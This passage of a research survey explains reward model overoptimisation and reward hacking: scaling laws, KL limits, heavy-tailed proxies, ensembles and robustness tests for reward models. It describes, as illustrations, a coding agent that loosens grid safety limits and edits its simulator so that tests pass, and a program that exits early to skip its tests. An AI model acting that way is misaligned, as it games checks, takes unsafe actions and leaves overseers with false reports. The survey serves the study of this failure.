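which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores well.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. A policy can drift a long way without changing either the proxy score or the gold score, and this drift still adds to the KL divergence. A KL limit chosen for best-of-n therefore doesn't carry over to training. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence.

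Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending training early, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

Random error in a proxy is not enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then, on average,

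gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the variances are equal, selecting harder still raises true performance, but only half as much as it raises the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true performance mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness.

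Other curves are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overestimates the reward of every response by the same amount. This proxy ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n never lowers the true reward. The article also lists patterns that theorists have derived, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement. A curve still rising at the largest tested budget is therefore weak evidence about larger budgets. Best-of-n also samples only from the starting policy, so its curve can miss exploits that become common during training.

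### What sets the budget

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than they expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

Policy size seemed to matter more in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of story writing that used language models as judges. With one type of judge, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about training step 130, one with 4 billion at about step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the 460-step run. This does not contradict the earlier result, because policies of different sizes may have moved different distances from their starting points by the same step.

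Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the budget should grow with the amount of preference data. In their model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The proxy learns from M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. No policy within a KL budget K can then gain more than

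σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K arises because the mean of a normal distribution can shift by at most σ√(2K) within a divergence of K. This matches the initial rise in Gao's curves. The limit from M arises because the comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which only about 2pM are relevant to a prompt, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget, K, should grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies raising it by only 2.3. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the most that any policy can gain rises by 14%.

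The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold gain. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well. The law does not give a developer a specific limit, because p is unknown and the researchers needed the gold score to locate each peak.

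Collecting fresh judgements during training can let a reward take more optimisation before true performance falls. Under Gao's formula for reinforcement learning, replacing the reward model k times at equal intervals adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

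### Turning the curve into a score

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, summarise the curves with a single number, the degree of overoptimisation γ. They fit Gao's best-of-n formula to a gold curve f and a proxy curve g, then divide the area between the curves by the area under the gold curve:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

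Here x is the square root of the KL divergence. Kim and colleagues describe k as the largest KL divergence, which is 5.93 for their 1,024 samples. Since x is a square root, k should be √5.93, or 2.435.

For the curves in the table, the gold score is f(x) = x(1 − 0.2x) and the proxy score is g(x) = x(1 − 0.05x). The area between them up to k is 0.05k³, or 0.72, and the area under the gold curve is k²/2 − 0.2k³/3, or 2.00. Dividing the first area by the second gives γ = 0.36. Using 5.93 as the upper limit instead of k would give 2.8. The gold score is still rising at k, so a positive γ does not mean that optimisation has started to do harm.

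The published values suggest that Kim and colleagues drew their curves differently. They graded each selected answer by its gold score or by whether it was correct, not by the proxy's own score. Measured against the gold score, the gold model has a γ of 0 and the weakest reward model has a γ of 0.99. This makes sense if f is the true gain when the gold reward picks the answer and g is the true gain when the proxy picks it. γ is then roughly the share of the available gain that is lost by picking with the proxy. With the two example curves in those roles, γ would be 0.27.

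On this reading, a reward that gives every response the same score has a γ of 1, because using it to pick answers amounts to picking at random, even though its G(b) is zero. A high γ can therefore mean that a reward is uninformative but not gameable.

Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using two policies. Each reward model had to score more than 500,000 answers. A straight-line fit on γ explained more than 70% of the variation in how well the policies did after reinforcement learning (r² > 0.7). γ also predicted best-of-64 accuracy, but that is less impressive because γ itself comes from best-of-n sampling.

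### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Benchmarks take far fewer resources to run. They measure how often a reward model gives the better response in a pair the higher score. Kim and colleagues built 16 benchmarks from the same mathematics problems and checked how well each one tracked γ.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before training on human feedback | 0.03 |
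| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 |

The design in the first row comes from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. It pairs human solutions, which average 219 tokens, with model-written solutions, which average 407, so a reward model can score well by preferring short answers. One small reward model ordered 95% of these pairs correctly, but only 20% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. Using it to choose among 64 answers gave 26% accuracy. Another reward model ordered only 66% of the original pairs correctly, but gave 53% accuracy when used to choose answers.

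The benchmarks that correlated most strongly with γ were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. One had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with performance after training, while the best predictor of performance reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, and recommend using γ as a check on benchmarks, not as a target for them. The evidence that prediction really declines among the benchmarks closest to γ is weak. They trained each policy on at most ten reward models, and for one policy the final accuracies ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%. Each accuracy was measured on 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

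Accuracy gives every pair equal weight, but optimisation depends mainly on the responses the reward model ranks highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n over all 1,000 picks the worst response. A reward model that shuffles the bottom 500 and ranks the rest correctly orders only 87.5% of pairs correctly, but picks the best response.

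Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then let each one serve as the gold model for the other nine. For each of the 90 combinations, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

J is the expected gold reward, π is the policy optimised on the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised on the gold model with the same settings. The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results.

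The most informative comparisons also depended on the optimiser. They were between middling and poor responses for best-of-n, and between good and middling responses for reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy further. Wen and colleagues found that using several responses per prompt predicted the outcome better than using pairs, even with the same number of labels. However, their proxies differed because of random label errors, so the correlations may not hold for a proxy with a systematic flaw that a policy can exploit.

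Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate judge was usually the worse one to train on. They compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer directly. The gold model was a larger direct-answer judge, trained on Reddit votes. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct-answer judge reached a higher gold rating. One reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

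This result depends heavily on the gold model, which may share the preferences of the other direct-answer judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare outputs from the two groups, it chose the direct-answer group in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point of the direct-answer run opened with the same line, which suggests that the policy may have been exploiting the gold model as well.

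### Why reward variance matters

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the starting policy writes for a prompt. For a simple policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each response y, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty changes that number at the rate

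π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

If all likely responses score about the same, the bracket is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Suppose a reward model gives 0.50 to the worse half of a policy's responses and 0.51 to the better half, and uses the rest of its scale for responses the policy almost never writes. It can rank responses perfectly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.000025. A reward model that gives the two halves 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, and training is initially 100 times as fast.

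Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward's variance to the power −1/3. The theorem covers language models in general, but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. For simpler policies with one number per response, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to train on than an almost entirely inaccurate one. The best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor choice for another.

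One experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, made by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. Training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Across the reward models tested, the gold gain after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from so few reward models, one of them artificial.

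Reward variance measures how fast a policy can change, whether or not it improves. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest proxy gains, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise as much. A reward with low variance may look robust after a short training run only because the policy has barely changed.

### When a KL budget does not protect

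Developers often limit KL divergence in the hope that a policy close to the starting one cannot do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

so that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite mean, then some policy reaches any chosen proxy reward within any KL limit, however small. The proof applies when the reward depends only on the finished text.

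Suppose the probability that the proxy reward exceeds x is 1/x² for all x above 1, which gives an average of 2. A policy can make extreme rewards more common in either of these ways:

| Rewards above | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |

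The second policy achieves the same proxy gain with about a seventieth of the KL divergence. If the reward is normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.0105 could raise its average by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can barely change it, so the "catastrophe" in these theorems is an enormous proxy gain with no true gain, rather than a collapse in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that a larger fixed KL limit would often give little true gain, because the policy could raise the proxy more by making its exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses. They do not prove this, and they note that training may never find such policies.

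They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the proxy's error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Independence is the doubtful condition, because a reward model that overrates long answers breaks it whenever length is also related to quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models were heavy-tailed. They mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also attacked the models by searching for text with unusually high scores. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13. Its average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

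Bounded rewards rule out this particular failure, because they have no extreme values. A policy can still game them, as in the coding example.

### When the optimiser becomes more capable

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment perfectly and finds the best policy for a fixed proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. They call the result catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold no higher than the best achievable without any information about the environment or the goal.

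One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards the agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted, so it would be much less dangerous.

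Their theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. In a simplified version, each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability p, independently of all others. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))] bits

The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy must identify enough safe outcomes to cover every situation.

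If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and V is 50%, the limit is about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues assume a far worse case for the coding agent, in which identifying one safe outcome takes terabytes and the proxy needs millions or billions of such outcomes. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare.

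The general theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. Reward models, however, are useful because they generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards, and argue that the requirement would remain enormous if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Their extension still allows no generalisation between groups.

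Limited optimisation can provably help even when the proxy contains very little information. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy and a strength of KL penalty that together produce a better policy than the best one chosen without information. The proof assumes finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true reward. It does not show how strong the penalty should be or whether a particular proxy is good enough.

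In this theory, capability includes how well the agent knows its environment, which KL divergence does not measure. A curve measured with one policy may therefore not hold for a more capable one. Gao and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own curves, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The theorem on catastrophe applies only to fixed rewards, and Marklund and colleagues suggest learning human preferences continuously as one way to avoid its conclusion.

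## What can be measured when the true reward is unknown?

Overoptimisation curves and distances between rewards both require the true reward or a trusted stand-in for it. A designer who has neither still knows something about the goal, such as which qualities matter most, which of two attempts is better, or how many crashes are too many. Several metrics use this partial knowledge. They are easier to compute, but they can only detect faults that the designer's knowledge covers.

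### The distortion index

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay a worker who has several tasks. They proved that the worker shifts effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI, with the designer as the employer and the trained system as the worker.

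In this model, the quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, and the reward scores only some of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all the dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. Let w_i be the true weight of dimension i and r_i its weight in the reward. The system acts as if a scored dimension had the weight λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an unscored one had (1 − λ)w_i. At λ = 0 it pursues only what the designers want, and at λ = 1 only the reward. Dividing these weights by the true ones gives the distortion index:

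D_i = λ(r_i/w_i) + (1 − λ) for a scored dimension

D_i = 1 − λ for an unscored dimension

Suppose the designers of a research assistant care about accuracy, a pleasant tone and admitting uncertainty, but the reward scores only the first two. The table uses λ = 0.5 and assumes quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best share of effort for each dimension is then proportional to the square of its weight.

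| Dimension | True weight | Reward weight | D | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Pleasant tone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0.3 | not scored | 0.5 | 23.7% | 5.4% |

The assistant puts twice the ideal effort into its tone and less than a quarter of the ideal effort into admitting uncertainty. Total true quality falls by about 4%.

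The index describes how far effort departs from the ideal, not how much effort a dimension gets. Wang and Huang state that a dimension with a higher index receives more effort, but their proof works only if all the true weights are equal. In the example, tone has a higher index than accuracy but gets less than a third as much effort.

They also treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little, but this rule depends on the scale of the reward. Halving both reward weights doesn't change how the reward ranks any two answers, but it lowers the index for accuracy to 0.8. Under the rule, that would mean too little effort on accuracy, yet in the model accuracy would still get 71.9% of the effort, which is more than the ideal. Comparing the indices of different dimensions is therefore safer than comparing each one with 1.

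### Can developers compute it in advance?

Wang and Huang say that developers can compute the index before deployment because they can inspect a reward model, whereas employers can rarely inspect their performance measures in the same way. Developers would ask experts or users for the true weights and find the reward's weights by calculating or testing how the score responds to each quality. To estimate λ, they would compare how the system behaves with and without evaluation.

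That comparison needs a trained system, so λ is unknown before training. The indices can still be ranked without it, because λ affects their size but not their order. Scored dimensions always rank by r_i/w_i, and unscored dimensions always come last.

Listing the dimensions is harder. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the number depends on how the analyst divides up quality. All unscored dimensions tie at 1 − λ, so the index doesn't show which of them will suffer most, and a quality that nobody listed has no index. The model also fits some exploits poorly. A program that calls `sys.exit(0)` to skip its tests passes without doing the task, which is different from spending too little effort on one quality.

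Even how much weight a reward gives to each quality can be difficult to measure. A reward model reads text, so its gradient shows how the score responds to changes in the text, not to changes in accuracy. Researchers would need to compare responses that differ in only one quality. Measurements of a model's internal components also call for caution. Nadaf (2026) examined two open reward models with *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, and found that the components that contributed most to a score were not the ones that changed it most when their activity was replaced. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, although each average comes from only three pairs of responses.

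Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If every tool adds one quality and one in ten pairs of tools adds another, 10 tools produce about 15 qualities and 100 tools produce 595. Scoring one quality per tool would then cover 69% of the qualities with 10 tools and 17% with 100.

A single overall grade can cover every quality, because coverage depends on which qualities affect the grade, not on how many numbers the grader reports. If the grade weighted every quality correctly, r_i would equal w_i throughout, every index would be 1, and there would be no distortion. The paper rejects a single grade as a solution on the grounds that one number covers only one dimension, but its own measure of true quality is also a single number.

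Wang and Huang did not test the index on data. Nadaf's library includes a version with a different formula, based on how well a set of test prompts covers each quality. Its scale is reversed, so a high value marks a neglected quality. Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one quality left out, using the index to predict which quality will suffer, and then training a policy to see whether it does. This would directly test the index's predictions, but Nadaf lists it among the experiments not yet run.

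### Agreement with human rankings

Ranking whole attempts avoids having to list and weigh their qualities. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how often a reward orders pairs of attempts as a person does. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* illustrates it with a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and the car that crashes on 10% of its trips make six pairs. The reward's order matches people's on five pairs and differs on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

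The same paper tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent must stay fed but cannot eat while thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and they reported less mental effort.

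The "expert" ranking in this study came from the task's evaluation metric, which is in effect the true reward. The result therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of an accurate ranking, but it doesn't show that people can produce one.

A second study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used human judgements and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. The judgements came from one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All 11 participants could see the return their reward gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six reached the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

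The groups are so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Participants who saw the coefficient also did only slightly less work, making 44 adjustments on average compared with 50 for the others.

The researchers then built a loss function from the coefficient so that a reward model could learn the weights directly. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reward's coefficient is not an independent check when it is calculated on the same comparisons used to fit the reward, so developers need to keep some comparisons out of the fitting.

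Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used the coefficient to choose which rewards to train agents on. In each round, a language model wrote ten rewards for a racing game, and the system trained agents on the five with the highest coefficients. A model that can interpret video then compared the agents in pairs, and its choices became the preferences for the next round. This model's choices matched those of human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 79% of the time.

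Ma and colleagues checked whether the coefficient could predict which of two trained agents the video model would prefer. It needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing, even though the check favored it by including the preferences used to calculate the coefficient among those to be predicted. The system itself collected only 40 preferences, 10 in each of four rounds, so Ma and colleagues doubt that the filter helped much.

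In the grid world, coefficients based on 12 attempts closely matched those based on 1,200. A full ranking of 12 attempts contains 66 pairs, so the small sample provides more comparisons than its size suggests.

### The crash risk that a reward accepts

Some comparisons are clear enough for a designer to judge without asking anyone. If a reward gets one of them wrong, it ranks that pair in the opposite order from the true reward, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward. The designer can find such a pair without knowing the rest of the true reward.

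Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this idea to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from the paper introducing CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earned 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

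The other two rewards preferred the parked car to a certain crash, but that does not mean they demanded safe driving. To find out how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues calculate the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for the crash risk gives

1 − p = [G(success) − G(parked)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

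One of the two rewards was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting for the full 20 seconds allowed returns −1. A driver who tries to cross therefore scores better on average than a car that never moves, as long as they crash in less than 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, of attempts. Since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, a 16.5% crash rate amounts to one collision every 110 metres.

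For a collision penalty of C, the accepted crash risk is 1.8/(C + 0.9). Lowering that risk to one crash in 10,000 crossings would require a penalty of about 18,000 instead of 10.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest of them favoured driving even with about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

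Such a large penalty might teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. The lower penalty is temporary, so the final reward still reflects the risk that people would accept.

The calculation is also useful outside driving. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing earns more on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, guessing earns more only when that chance is above 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%.

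The paper has six other checks, including whether the reward leaves out an outcome that matters or counts one twice. Another is whether the reward encourages a particular way of driving instead of measuring results. At least 13 of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed had rewards of this kind, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. They studied eight of these papers in detail, and none separated such terms from the true reward or showed that, like potential shaping, they left the best policy unchanged.

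All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved well. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train for longer than they did while adjusting the reward. If so, good behaviour during design is evidence only of how the agent behaves with less training than it gets in the final run.

Failing one of the clear comparisons proves that a reward is flawed, but a reward can pass them all and still be open to exploits that the designer did not think to include. These checks also need an estimate of the return for each outcome, which is easy to get from a handwritten formula. For a learned reward model, someone has to write responses that represent the outcomes and then score them.

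### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can also look for warning signs without collecting more human judgements. They can train several reward models and treat a response as suspect if the models give it very different scores, because an exploit that earns a high score from one model may not earn one from the others.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a larger model as the true reward. They compared averaging the five scores with two more cautious rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

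With best-of-n sampling, true reward did not fall under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 samples, but it did fall under the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented a fall only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results support using disagreement as a defence during training, but they are weaker evidence that low disagreement before training means a reward is safe. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

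Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses shared errors. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c that they all share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the J scores for one response. The shared error moves all the scores together, so it is absent from the first formula but appears in full in the second, however many models there are. The table compares two five-model ensembles whose individual models are all equally inaccurate.

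| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Var(c) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Var(u) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Variance of the average's error | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The ensemble with a tenth of the disagreement has more than four times the error variance, and adding models to it barely reduces that variance. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, averaging J models gives the same error variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.9, five models are equivalent to 1.09 independent models, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.11.

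Selection makes the remaining error worse. If errors are normally distributed with variance v and average zero for each prompt, the response that best-of-n selects is overrated by at most √(2v · log n) on average. For n = 1,000, this limit is 1.7 for the ensemble with independent errors and 3.6 for the other ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone are not enough to detect an error that the models share and that varies from one response to another. Researchers also need an assumption or an outside measure of quality. To see why, suppose all five models give an extra point to long answers that don't deserve it. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the models had made no mistake.

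The outside measure has its own errors. If developers treat one stronger model as the truth, its mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Developers calculate each reward model's apparent error against each measure, then calculate how the two sets of errors vary together. On average, the measures' mistakes cancel out and the ensemble's real errors remain. Two similar language models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate model acting as judge.

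## How easily is a learned reward model fooled?

Researchers can also test a reward model directly, by editing responses in ways that shouldn't change which one is better or by searching for bad responses that score high. The edits mainly measure brittleness and the search measures gameability, and a reward model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its grade, but the models often missed reasoning that the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

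### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the prompts and responses in RewardBench. Some apply a fixed template, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech-recognition mistakes. The rest are subject-specific, such as renaming the variables in a program.

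Even a harmless edit can slightly lower quality, since a response wrapped in quotation marks looks worse. Wu and colleagues therefore usually make the same edit to both responses in a pair and check the ranking instead of the scores. Their metric is

drop = accuracy on the original pairs − accuracy on the edited pairs

using only the pairs to which the edit applies. They tested ten leading reward models and found large drops across models and edits, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always presents its final answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so the model had relied partly on the format.

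Some of these edits also test how easily a reward model can be gamed. One adds comments that label every line of the better program as bad and every line of the worse program as good. A policy could write such comments, so a reward model whose scores follow them can be exploited.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, and compared it with a standard one.

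| Type of prompt | Standard model | Drop (points) | Paraphrase-trained model | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% to 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% to 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% to 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% to 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% to 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% to 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% to 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% to 69.1% | 15.8 |

Paraphrase training nearly halved the accuracy drop on difficult chat, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. On safety prompts, the paraphrase-trained model had the smaller drop even though it was less accurate both before and after the edits. Interpreting a drop therefore requires knowing the starting accuracy.

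The drop in accuracy can also understate brittleness, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If an edit reverses 25 of 100 rankings, 20 that were correct and 5 that were wrong, accuracy falls by only 15 points.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a related metric to evaluate their method, REFORM. W is the accuracy on the original pairs, which they call the win rate, and W′ is the win rate after an edit. They report the percentage drop, which relative to the original win rate is

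100 · (W − W′) / W

Their edits make responses longer, or capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words. One of their reward models has an original win rate of only 63.3%, so a relative drop of 21% would reduce it to chance (50%). A model that starts at 95% would have to drop by 47% to reach chance, so the same percentage drop can leave one model guessing and another well above chance.

Researchers can also prepare a fixed set of bad responses that use known tricks. RewardHackBench, from *HARVE* (2026), pairs each bad response with a good response to the same prompt. Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but one model did so in only 21.4% of pairs in the "hedge stripping" category. Size alone did not help, and a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

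### Training an attacker

A fixed set of tricks can miss weaknesses peculiar to one reward model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a language model to find them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the disagreement between two reward models as a sign that a response is bad. For each response y to a prompt x, the attacker earns

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

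R₁ is the score from the target model and R₂ is the score from a second reward model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the target model's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt. A response that the target scores at or below T(x) earns less than any response it scores above T(x).

The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so that the attacker searches for responses that the second model scores low. Suppose λ is 10 and T(x) is 0. A response that scores 1.5 on the target and 1.2 on the second model gets a reward of −10.5. One that scores 0.8 and −2 gets 20.8, despite its lower target score. With equal weights, the attacker might settle on good responses that both models score highly but by different amounts.

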